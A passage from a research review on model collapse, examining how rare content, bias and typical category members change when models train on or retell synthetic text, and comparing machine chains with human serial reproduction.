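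Zhang and colleagues distinguished a rare category from its core, the category's most characteristic members. They counted a chain as failed if the core's share of the output fell below half its original level. For nine of ten kinds of model, forecasts of the risk of failure after six rounds differed from the observed risk by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard version of the image-generation method DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points.

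The method assumes that a given state leads to the same range of outcomes in every round. Standard DDIM violated this assumption because it accumulated strange examples, which made up 47% of its output in the rare region by the sixth round. Language models may violate it too. In the LLaMA-2 chains, the score for consistent sentence structure was 0.43 after one generation and then rose, but it was 0.44 after five generations and then fell. A forecast based on that score alone could not predict both the rise and the fall.

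The core of a rare category, its most typical examples, needs its own measurement because it can shrink while the category as a whole keeps its share. Zhang and colleagues trained models on pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20% of them bags. In one set of chains, they added random noise to the models' output before reusing it. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had turned some T-shirts into poor bags and made some good bags less recognizable. Without the noise, typical bags kept 82% of their share.

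A rare category can therefore keep its share of the data while its typical members disappear. In a collection of news reports, the share of barn weddings might stay at 5% even as the descriptions lose everything that distinguishes a barn from a church hall, and counting barn weddings would not reveal this loss.

### When do common patterns gain more than chance predicts?

When a form with a direct competitor disappears, the competitor becomes more common. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier English-to-French translation experiments in which systems overused the masculine "président" for "president". Under repeated training, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. A translator has to choose one form or the other, so the masculine presumably gained what the feminine lost. Rhetorical questions have no single competitor, so if they disappear, their share can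 spread over many other sentences.

If the more common form spreads in one chain, that is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the more common form usually takes over eventually by chance alone. Chance is a poor explanation only if the common form's average share rises across many chains or the same patterns grow repeatedly, as the regular verbs did in all five runs.

Proskurina and colleagues looked for exaggerated gender stereotypes in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread equally over 28 professions, and then on biographies written by models. To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between two professions for each person, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and for women in each profession. The bias score is the average of the squared differences, so a higher score means a larger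 gender gap in accuracy.

The models wrote new biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human-written one or by following three human-written examples. The researchers then trained either the latest model or a fresh copy of the starting model.

| How the model wrote | Model trained each time | Gap before synthetic data | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
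| Continued a human opening | Latest | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Followed three examples | Latest | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued a human opening | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Followed three examples | Fresh copy | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in all four conditions and remained clearly larger in three. In the first condition, the gaps for several professions widened in their original direction. The model became relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors, which suggests it was strengthening existing associations.

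The model in the second row, the exception, may show a smaller gap because it lost useful associations along with the stereotypes. By the fifth round, its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. After one round in the first condition, the gap had reached 15.8 while the general knowledge score had barely changed, which supports their claim. They also cite perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over five rounds, but they measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the biographies the models generated became easier to predict.

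Their main results do not show how much the gap would vary between repeated chains. In the third condition, it fell from 17.4 to 14.2 in one round and then rose to 18.3, so a difference of a few points may mean little. The original fine-tuning on human biographies had also raised the gap, from 10.3 to 13.2. Another test, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a similar alternative, gave a different result in the first condition, rising from 58% to 61% and then falling to 56%. The evidence for amplification is suggestive but weaker than the evidence for regular verbs.

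Bias can also shrink when it starts high. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma-2-2b-it wrote new instructions based on earlier ones for three generations, without retraining. The starting instructions mentioned stereotyped occupations to different degrees. The researchers measured bias by how close an instruction's meaning was to typical male or female examples, and by how often pronouns matched the stereotype for an occupation.

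| Starting level | Bias in meaning, start to end | Bias in pronouns, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 to 0.109 | 0.200 to 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 to 0.134 | 0.467 to 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 to 0.203 | 0.542 to 0.535 |

On the first measure, bias rose by 36% from the low starting level and fell by 26% from the other two. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has its own level of bias, between 0.11 and 0.13, and that chains move toward it from above or below. That range is uncertain because the chain with the highest bias was still far from it after three generations.

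They treat the pronoun results as a different pattern, but the same explanation fits them if the model's default on that measure is higher, at a little over 0.5. In that case, two of the starting levels were below the default and rose, while the third was already close to it and hardly moved. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because each measure has only three starting points.

This would also explain why studies of bias can disagree. A chain amplifies a stereotype if the starting material contains less of it than the model produces by default, and weakens it if the material contains more. These chains used prompts, but fine-tuning could work similarly, because the base model's defaults influence every generation. Researchers could test this by starting a training chain with biographies in which most nurses are men and seeing whether women gradually become the majority.

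## Do rare cases survive when human data is kept and synthetic data is selected?

In most experiments that produced model collapse, each generation's text replaced the text before it, so later models had no source for anything an earlier model had dropped. Developers can instead keep their human text, add new human text in every round, or choose which synthetic text to use. These methods can limit the damage, but researchers usually judge them by a model's average error on human text, which can stay low while rare cases disappear.

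### Replacing old text or keeping it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In some chains, the next model trained only on the new stories. In others, it trained on the original stories plus everything earlier models had written.

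With replacement, error on the original kind of story rose with each generation, and by the eighth, one model was writing nonwords such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, error stayed level or fell. This held at temperatures of 0.3 and 1. Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from, so the researchers ran further chains in which each model received a collection as large as the accumulated one but written entirely by its predecessor. Error still rose, although more slowly, so the amount of text does not explain the whole difference.

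Linear regression shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose a model predicts the number of wedding guests from the size of the venue and the time of year. Each generation fits its predictions to the data, then generates new guest numbers by adding random noise to those predictions. The first model's average squared error is

E = σ²d / (m − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples per generation. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had proved that with replacement, every round adds the same error again, so the nth model has an error of nE. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that with accumulation, the error is

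E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. The terms shrink because the tenth batch of data, for example, makes up only a tenth of the collection when it arrives. Its noise shifts the predictions a tenth as much, which adds a hundredth as much squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 100E with replacement but only 1.63E with accumulation.

However, TinyStories is a poor test of rare content. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the collection contains no human text and probably few unusual facts or constructions. The experiment shows the benefit of keeping the original data, even when that data is synthetic.

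Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, for ten generations. They also returned to the bell curve that Shumailov and colleagues had used to prove that collapse is inevitable with replacement. If the data accumulate, the expected variance settles at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

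times its original value, where n is now the number of examples per generation. With ten examples, the curve keeps 84% of its variance, and with 100 it keeps 98%.

Training on all the data takes more compute as the collection grows. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which the developer keeps everything but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. Error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually leveled off.

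The compromise is riskier for rare cases. Suppose journalists wrote 50,000 reports, five of which mention a goat setting off an alarm, and no model ever mentions one. After nine synthetic rounds of the same size, the collection contains 500,000 reports. All five goat reports are still there, but they are now one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000. A random sample of 50,000 has a 59% chance of containing none of them. The next model can be trained on a different sample, so the loss need not be permanent, whereas in a strict chain it would be. But even if a developer trains on the entire collection, such incidents will be ten times rarer in the training data than in the journalists' reports.

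Kazdan and colleagues found that a small amount of synthetic data reduced error when real data was scarce, but any amount increased it when real data was plentiful. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained language models on different mixtures of real and synthetic data and found that performance tended to fall as the synthetic share rose.

### What accumulation depends on

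Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied accumulation for maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable and is roughly how language models learn. They proved that every model in the chain stays close to the original distribution if two main conditions hold: small changes in the parameters produce only small, smooth changes in the probabilities, and each generation adds enough examples. The number of examples required grows very slowly with the length of the chain, so the guarantee holds even as the human share of the data approaches zero.

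Without smoothness, accumulation can fail at the second model. In one constructed example, it fails by amplifying a rare error rather than by losing a rare true case. The real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to numbers between 2 and 3. However large the sample, there is a fixed chance that such a number appears in its output. Some of the available models have an extremely narrow spike, and placing the spike on the stray number makes the combined data far more probable under the model. The second model therefore puts its spike there and ends up far from the true distribution, even though its training set still contains all the real data.

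Barzilai and Shamir call their examples artificial and think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. But their theorem also assumes that each model samples from exactly the distribution it has learned. A developer who lowers the temperature or excludes improbable words breaks that assumption.

The guarantee is also weaker for rare cases than it sounds. One of the distances it limits, called total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the limit is 0.01, events with a combined probability of 1% could still vanish.

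### How average error hides lost cases

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse partly because they define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. The right-hand column below applies each definition to an invented case in which barn weddings make up 5% of the human reports and a model almost stops writing about them but otherwise stays the same.

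| Definition of collapse | Has this model collapsed? |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | No |
| Average error rises at all | Yes |
| Average error grows without limit over the generations | No |
| Variety shrinks toward zero | No |
| Extra data reduces error at a different rate | Possibly |
| Distinct groups in the data disappear or merge | Yes, if barn weddings form a group |
| Rare real cases disappear | Yes |
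| Content appears that the original distribution could not produce | No |

Researchers have disagreed about results because they define collapse differently. In one experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because error had stopped rising.

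Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish average error over all real data from the error on rare data alone. If rare reports make up 0.1% of a collection and a model's error on them doubles from 4 to 8, the average rises by only 0.004, so a tiny improvement on ordinary reports would hide the doubling.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar in image generation. They trained simple image generators on 200,000 photographs of faces. Error rose much more slowly when generated pictures accumulated alongside the originals than when they replaced them, and the generated faces still differed in major ways, such as gender. But the generators no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. This evidence is suggestive because it comes from sample pictures, but it is the most direct sign in these studies that keeping the original data can limit average error without preserving less common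 details.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. Human text stays online after a model is trained, and developers already hold large collections of it. Chance alone would also take a very long time to destroy all variety. In chains like the coin-flip one, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size. With the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text they cite, developers could train trillions of models before that happened.

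That calculation applies to total collapse, which they acknowledge is only the most extreme outcome. The rarest content can disappear in a single generation. The goat, for example, had a 37% chance of appearing in none of the thousand reports.

Schaeffer and Kazdan expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect models to lose some rare data, though it is unclear to them how much or how quickly. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected definitions of model collapse other than average error to how data build up over time. They helped run the main accumulation experiments, so their review partly judges their own work. That makes their concession about rare data more persuasive.

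### Adding fresh data every time

Old human text can't describe new events, so a developer might also add fresh human data in every generation. Fu et al. (2025) showed in *A Theoretical Perspective* that, in theory, a constant share of human data can be enough to stabilize a chain. But the chain can stabilize at a distribution different from the original.

Two papers from 2026 examine this for diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, a fraction α of each training set is fresh and the latest model generates the rest. When each round adds only a small error, the effect of an error made m generations ago shrinks by a factor of

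(1 − α)^(2m).

With 10% fresh data, an error from ten generations ago keeps 12% of its original effect, and with 50% it keeps about a millionth. In the experiment, models learned clusters of points in ten dimensions for 20 generations. The clusters remained stable with 90% fresh data, spread out somewhat with 50%, and dispersed with 10%. The damage therefore looked like growing noise rather than a retreat to the most typical points.

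In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same three researchers, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, then worked out where such a chain ends. Diffusion models stop just before removing all the noise because the last steps are numerically unstable. Every generated picture therefore keeps a little blur, which the next model learns as part of the data. Even if learning is otherwise perfect, the chain ends with a mixture in which a share α of the data has been blurred this way once, α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times, and so on.

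If one generation keeps a fraction r of some feature of the distribution, adding up this mixture shows that the feature ends at

αr / (1 − (1 − α)r)

of its original strength. Fine features have a lower r than coarse ones, and repeated training widens the gap:

| Fresh data in each generation | Coarse feature, r = 0.99 | Fine feature, r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 82% |
| 10% | 91% | 47% |
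| 1% | 50% | 8% |

Fine details are not the same as rare cases, though. In this theory, a small cluster of unusual pictures keeps its share of the total but blurs and moves closer to the other clusters until they merge. This resembles the experiment with noisy pictures of bags, where the category kept its share while its most typical members declined. The researchers also proved that the accumulated blur disappears if each generation stops removing noise a little closer to the end than the one before and the leftover noise shrinks toward zero. Most language models do not generate text by removing noise, so these results apply to them only by analogy.

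### Choosing which synthetic data to keep

Developers can also discard poor synthetic data before training on it. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues argue that such verification can prevent collapse, and examine when it works. Developers can run generated code, for example, and reject what fails. For summaries, Feng and colleagues used measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference, and kept the closest matches.

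These checks differ in how they treat unusual content. A test of whether code works accepts a strange solution as readily as a common one, but a similarity filter can reject an accurate text because it is unusual. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of reports about church and garden weddings but only 60% of those about barn weddings, perhaps because its reference collection contains few of them. If the models otherwise reproduce the frequencies exactly and each generation replaces the last, the share of reports about barn weddings falls from 5% to 3.4% after one round and 0.7% after five.

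Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, show that keeping the original data does not prevent the loss of rare cases. They consider organizations, such as hospitals, that cannot share their records and so can compare synthetic data only with their own. A hospital that has never treated a rare disease may reject accurate synthetic examples of it. Qiao and colleagues also prove that if each round adds only the outputs closest to a fixed target, the variance of the accumulated data shrinks to zero.

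Suppose the target is the average of the original data and each round keeps the half of the outputs closest to it. Their equations then imply that, with large samples, the collection retains about 14% of its original variance after ten rounds and 2% after 100. All the original data remains, but after 100 rounds it makes up less than 1% of the collection. Accumulating data without selection would have preserved nearly all the variance.

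In the experiments, ten parties held different and uneven parts of an image collection. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced four times as many pictures as needed, and a selection method chose a quarter of them. The table shows recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover, for three collections.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
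|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Three standard methods, local references | 0.35–0.47 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Two methods that combine the parties' references | 0.57–0.58 | 0.63–0.71 | 0.62–0.71 |

Selection by a local reference did worse than random choice only on CIFAR-10. On faces it did much better, probably because, as Qiao and colleagues suggest, even an incomplete set of faces shows what most faces have in common. Combining the parties' references, which their methods do without exchanging the original images, gave the best recall on all three collections. The experiments did not keep the original training images in the collection, so they test biased selection but not whether human data would have offset it.

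*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also proposes having a model check its own output when real data is scarce. That may catch errors, but a model that has nearly forgotten barn weddings seems unlikely to judge reliably whether a report about one is realistic.

Selection can also remove kinds of information instead of individual examples. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied programs that pick the most useful measurements before training, such as a few genes out of 4,088. When earlier models supplied the outcomes to predict, the programs increasingly picked different genes than they would have with real outcomes. Accumulating data helped only if the relevant genes still ranked above the others in the combined data, because more data makes a ranking more precise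 but can't correct a wrong one.

### How much of the web do machines write?

Estimates of how much online writing is machine-written differ mainly because they are based on different pages. Graphite, a company that advises websites on search rankings, sampled 55,400 English-language articles published since 2020 and ran them through three AI detectors, whose error rates it puts below 2%. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), 35.9% of new articles were mostly machine-written within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48% were within two. The share has stayed at about half since early 2025.

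The Pew Research Center found a much lower figure for the web as a whole. In July 2026, about 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The share was about 10% on .com sites and 1% on .edu and .gov sites. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, it was over a third. Search Engine Journal notes that Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, while Graphite counted only articles. Search Engine Journal also cites a preprint from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, which found that 35% of new websites in mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

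These figures support Schaeffer and colleagues' view that synthetic text is accumulating alongside human text. They do not show the synthetic share of any model's training data, because developers filter what they collect and add text from other sources. Machine-written pages can also contain new information. If a reporter asks a model to turn notes about a goat and a fire alarm into an article, the article adds to the web a report of a rare event that no model would have generated on its own.

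### Synthetic text in current training

Developers also generate synthetic training text deliberately, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a framework for doing so. The work it cites includes a recipe for rephrasing web pages, a guide to generating trillions of tokens, and a set of personas that the chip company NVIDIA uses in training its Nemotron models. The personas are invented people whose characteristics match real-world statistics, which could keep a model from writing about the same few kinds of people. However, matching the overall statistics does not guarantee that unusual combinations of characteristics appear.

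Rephrasing a page is safer for rare facts than asking a model to write from memory, because the model has the original page in its prompt. It may even help the next model learn those facts by repeating them. If a developer keeps a page and adds four rephrased versions, each with a 50% chance of including some minor fact, the fact appears three times on average instead of once. But the page's main point appears five times, so the minor fact still becomes less prominent by comparison. If the developer discards the original, there is about a 6% chance that none of the remaining versions includes the fact.

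Those percentages are invented, and none of the studies discussed here measured how often rephrasing preserves uncommon facts. Zeng's handover briefs suggest that a strong model can keep nearly all of them when instructed to, but Peters and Chin-Yee's medical summaries suggest that it may drop the qualifications.

None of these studies measured whether a deployed model has lost rare content because of synthetic training data. The experiments used small models, fine-tuning, pictures or mathematical examples. Less varied output from a deployed model would not be enough evidence, because training on human preferences can also reduce variety. A larger model might also learn more rare facts even if its training data contained fewer. A convincing test would train two otherwise identical models, one with synthetic text and one without, and compare them on a fixed set of rare facts and expressions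 from human writing.

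## Where does the comparison with human retelling fail?

Few experiments on machine chains included human participants, so comparisons with people usually rest on separate studies with different texts and instructions. Some researchers have given people and models the same task, but their results differ on whether people or models change a text more, partly because the participants had different instructions and only some had to work from memory.

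### People and models on the same task

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) used 116 short happy and sad stories that online workers had written for an earlier study. Other workers read a story for at least 40 seconds, then retold it from memory. Each chain had three retellings. ChatGPT received the same instructions, and each of its retellings used a different ChatGPT account.

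ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in its first retelling and changed them little afterward. People cut less at first but kept shortening and rewriting. In each human retelling, 55% to 60% of the concepts had not appeared in the previous version.

One story describes a lonely old man who bores his neighbors with politics while his wife is away caring for a grandchild. All three ChatGPT versions keep this situation. In the last human version, the grandson is ill, and the wife prefers being with the boy because she and her husband fight about politics.

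Some of this invention seems to be an attempt to repair garbled text. The first person to retell the story wrote that someone is "working or interested in political views" and that the man dislikes such views. The second person turned this into a coherent disagreement between husband and wife. The workers had to write only 60 characters, so careless writing may account for part of the human figure. The result on ChatGPT's repetition comes from an early version of the program.

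*Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) compared people with five somewhat newer models in chains of five summaries, each 50 to 60 words long. Its score for unsupported content was 1 minus the probability, estimated by another model, that the source text implied the summary. People averaged 0.54 and the models between 0.18 and 0.34, so the human summaries were less faithful to the source.

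Acharjee and colleagues conclude that chains of models drift most and that human chains are more stable, but their own table contradicts this. On their measure of change per step, people scored 0.24 and the models 0.11 to 0.21. They also report separate scores for how well the source supports the summaries and for unsupported content, but the two add up to almost exactly 1 in all six groups, so they are really one measurement. The table lists five models, but the paper's limitations section mentions only Llama 3 8B.

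They also claim that mixed chains of people and models beat chains of either alone. But the mixed chains had only two steps, which gave them fewer chances to add errors. Even so, one model, Compound Beta, had slightly less unsupported content after five steps by itself (0.178) than either kind of mixed chain had after two (0.181 and 0.198).

In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024), Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues ran chains with grids of 49 red and white squares. People saw a grid for five seconds and reproduced it from memory, while GPT-4 had the image in its prompt and wrote out the colors as ones and zeros. In other chains, one participant described the grid in words and the next drew it from the description. The researchers ran 100 chains of each kind with people and another 100 of each kind with GPT-4.

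GPT-4 changed the grids more per step than people did, although only people had to remember anything. The model may have misread many of the images. Yet the human grids became simpler than GPT-4's, even though they changed less per step.

Describing the grids in words simplified them more in the human chains than in GPT-4's. Kumar and colleagues infer that GPT-4 represents images in a form closer to language than people do. This inference is uncertain, because frequent misreading could also have kept GPT-4's grids complicated.

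The instructions can even reverse whether people or AI invent more. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o to elaborate creatively on a story about John, who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. After 25 rounds, people were still writing about John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o had moved on to dreams and the cosmos. Participants chose which of their neighbors' stories to build on, so a popular story could spread. Judging by the number of participants, there was also probably only one network of people and one of GPT-4o, which makes the contrast less certain.

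In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), six people or six copies of GPT-4 Turbo took turns planning, writing, reviewing and revising a story. People more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while the model mostly paraphrased and elaborated. GPT-4 Turbo was already an old model when the study appeared in October 2026, and none of these five comparisons with people tested a current one.

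### Memory and exact copying

A person who retells a story usually has to remember it, while a model has it in the prompt. Breithaupt and colleagues found that words people learn early in life, which are easier to recall, were more likely to survive in human chains, probably because people were retelling from memory. They found no such effect in ChatGPT's retellings.

So forgetting can't explain why models lose details, though it can for people. But a model can still damage a text when the whole text is in its prompt. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models real working documents, such as accounts, recipes and sheet music in text form, and asked for an edit and then its reverse. For example, a model split an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session merged them again by date. A model that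 made no errors would restore the original. Ten of these round trips made a chain of 20 steps, each with the complete current document in the prompt.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

A score of 100 means that nothing of substance changed, so these models lost about a quarter of the content on average. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models tested preserved almost perfectly. The scores don't measure whether the damaged documents became more typical, but they show that models can lose content when rewriting a text even if they can see all of it.

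Language models can make mistakes even when they only have to copy text. Zeng's chains preserved names, numbers and codes very well, but the messages were short. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to copy long strings of two symbols or long lists of measurements. The models failed more often on more repetitive strings.

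Wen and colleagues suggest that a model copies text by finding a passage in the source that matches what it has just written, then writing whatever comes next. In the string 011001100111, the sequence 011 occurs three times, followed twice by 0 and once by 1, so the model can easily continue from the wrong place. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also reports that leading models copied random strings accurately but failed on repetitive ones. Given 300 identical characters to copy, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped early and once wrote nothing.

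Regularity helps people reproduce a text because they can remember a rule instead of every item, but it can make a model lose its place. A person can reproduce 300 copies of the letter b by remembering "b, 300 times", but would struggle with 30 random letters.

Errors in copying ordinary text can look more like human errors. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models with four to eight billion parameters to quote passages from contracts, scientific articles and code. The models sometimes ran past the end of the passage or replaced part of it with something plausible. When they replaced text, the correct token was typically a close second choice. These replacements resemble assimilation, but the researchers did not test whether the new text was more typical than the original.

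### Does a model's chain settle after one step?

ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first step, both with Breithaupt and colleagues' stories and in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's version of Kashima's experiment. If this were true in general, later summaries in a model chain would mostly repeat the first.

Laban and colleagues' chains did not settle so quickly. For the three models in the table, the first round trip caused only about a fifth of the total damage. GPT-5 fell from 91.5 after one round trip to 48.3 after ten, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 91.1 to 64.1, so a high early score did not guarantee a high final one. Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article also lost details over about 20 steps.

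The task probably explains much of the difference. Once a model has reduced a story to three plain sentences, there is little left to remove in the next retelling, but a model asked to reorganize a long document can make new mistakes each time. Human chains can settle too, as Allport and Postman saw when their messages became short, so early settling does not clearly distinguish models from people.

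Models sometimes settle into an unusual pattern of alternating between two wordings. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), this tended to happen when models paraphrased the same sentence 15 times in a row. In one sentence, for example, a "safeguard" became a "protection" and then a "safeguard" again. The researchers generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable, which encourages repetition, but the cycles persisted when they varied the instructions and increased the randomness.

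### Copies of one model and groups of people

A loop like this is easy to produce when the same habits apply at every step, as in a chain of copies of one model. The closest human equivalent is Xu and Griffiths's experiment in which people unknowingly received their own earlier answers. We can learn a lot about one model from a hundred chains of its copies, but those chains don't sample a population the way a hundred chains of different people do.

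People's answers vary more than the models'. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the most common human grid appeared 19 times in one condition and 10 in the other, while GPT-4's appeared 224 and 102 times. These totals count a grid again whenever it recurs within a chain, so they overstate how many chains ended alike, but the gap is still large. Li and colleagues measured how much stories written from the same prompt differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The human stories scored 0.53 and GPT-4 Turbo's scored 0.19.

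Groups of people can still converge. In Li and colleagues' study, the differences among the human stories shrank by 0.11 between the first draft and the last revision, while those among the model's stories grew by 0.02. The human stories may have converged because every participant saw the original prompt. In one chain, a draft about a young man asleep on a bench had little to do with the prompt. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first moments of consciousness, which fitted the prompt much better.

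Using several different models makes a chain more like a group of people, but perhaps not by much. When Wang and colleagues alternated among four models from three developers, the two-step cycles continued. The researchers suggest that the models prefer some of the same wordings. Models do differ in other ways. Perez and colleagues found that some shortened texts and others lengthened them. The text in a mixed chain may therefore settle into familiar phrases while its length keeps changing.

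Griffiths and Kalish's theory assumes that every learner has the same prior. They developed it to explain how human languages change, but this assumption fits copies of one model better than a group of people.

### What a training chain passes on

A training chain passes on how often events appear rather than a single story, so it can distort those frequencies even when every text is accurate. For example, the share of reports about barn weddings could fall from 5% to 1% while every remaining report is still correct. A researcher has to count events across the whole collection to notice the loss.

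Models lost rare forms at a similar rate to human language learners, but the circumstances differ. Children also say "goed", and they stop because the adults around them keep saying "went". When synthetic text replaces human text, models have no comparable source of correct forms. The models had also already learned "went" at the start of each generation, whereas a child starts without knowing any English.

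For a closer comparison, researchers could teach people and models the same small invented language, like the 27-word one in Kirby, Cornish and Smith's experiment. Each learner's answers would become the next learner's lessons. The models would have to learn by changing their parameters, because a model with the word list in its prompt could look up the answers.

### Does emotion separate people from models?

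People and models don't consistently differ in how they change emotion when retelling. Models have toned down emotional posts, and people have sometimes amplified a sense of danger. But in Breithaupt and colleagues' study, human readers' ratings of how happy or sad the stories were stayed almost level over three retellings, whether people or ChatGPT retold them.

The type of text may explain this. The writers of these stories were told to avoid words like "happy" and "sad", so the events conveyed the feeling. A summary that keeps the old man alone at his window is still sad. A summary can more easily drop the capital letters and crying in Ghafouri and Ferrara's most intense post. Their chains were also much longer. The people who amplified a danger already had opinions about it. A fair comparison would have to give people and AI the same kind of text.

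### Why Bartlett's own story is a poor test for models

Giving a current model "The War of the Ghosts" may not be a fair test of whether it repeats the changes that Bartlett described. The story was new to his participants, but the model's training data may include many copies of it, along with Bartlett's examples of how people changed it and decades of commentary on them.

A model's prior knowledge of the story could affect the result in opposite ways. If one summary omits the seal hunt, a later model might restore it from its training, which would make the chain look more faithful than it is. A model that recognizes the experiment might also drop the ghosts because it has learned that people dropped them when retelling the story. A researcher who saw only the final text could not separate these effects from those of ordinary summarizing.

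Changing some details of the story would help show whether a model is reproducing the published version from its training data. Suppose the young men hunt deer instead of seals and the wounded man dies at noon instead of sunrise. If "seals" and "sunrise" came back during the chain, they would almost certainly have come from the published version. Other well-known materials carry the same risk. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used stories from earlier experiments, so ChatGPT's training data might have included some of those stories or descriptions of the results.

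New stories would not stop a model from recognizing the type of experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports a test in which six recent models tried to infer the purpose of 576 simulated social experiments from the instructions alone. They succeeded in 65% of cases overall and in about 73% for experiments on how information spreads. Older models averaged 51%, but on a smaller set of studies, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

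Recognition may also change behavior. In one of the experiments, agents knew who was friends or enemies with whom and decided how to treat one another. In 61% of cases, the relationships formed patterns that a well-known social psychology theory predicts, and agents often mentioned the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34%. The second version also gave them less direct information, so recognition might not explain the whole drop.

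### A fairer experiment

A fair comparison would use new, unpublished stories, each in two versions. The mayor might arrive at the wedding by car in one version and by tractor in the other. Both details would play the same role at the same point in the story, but the car would be much more expected. Each version could contain twelve such details, six expected and six surprising. To measure what people and models expect, the researchers would first ask the models and a separate group of people to fill in the missing details without seeing either version.

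People and models would receive the same instructions and length limits. Some chains would aim for complete accuracy and others for a natural retelling to a friend. To separate memory from other causes, the researchers could vary what participants see:

- People and models write with the whole previous version in view.
- People and models write a 30-word note, lose access to the text, and retell the story from the note. For the models, a fresh copy would receive only the note.
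- People retell the story from memory without a note.

The chains should have at least five steps, because in Kashima's study surprising details sometimes survived better than typical ones at first but worse later. Chains that use copies of one current model should be compared with chains that mix models from several developers. As a human counterpart to the single-model chains, some people could retell their own earlier versions after a delay.

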